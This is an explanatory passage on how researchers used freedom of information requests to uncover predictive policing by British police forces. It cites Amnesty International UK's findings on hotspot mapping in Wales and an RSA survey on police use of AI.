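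The AI Act does not apply to British police, so researchers in Britain have relied on freedom of information requests, as Amnesty International UK did for its 2025 research on police prediction. Its *Police secrecy in attempting to predict crime by racist profiling of communities* reports that all the forces in Wales confirmed using hotspot mapping. South Wales Police also confirmed that it was trialling risk assessments of individuals, but Amnesty said that the data and how the force used them remained secret.

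An earlier attempt seems to have gone worse. The Royal Society of Arts asked every UK force whether it used AI or automated systems to make policing decisions, and its report *Artificial intelligence in the police force* says only a small minority would confirm either way. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. A hotspot map can be just a count of past crimes, so a force could truthfully say it did not use AI while sending patrols to the places on its map. Amnesty wants the government to ban these systems and to set up a public register of the data-based systems that authorities use. An auditor could at least use the register to find out which forces to ask for records.
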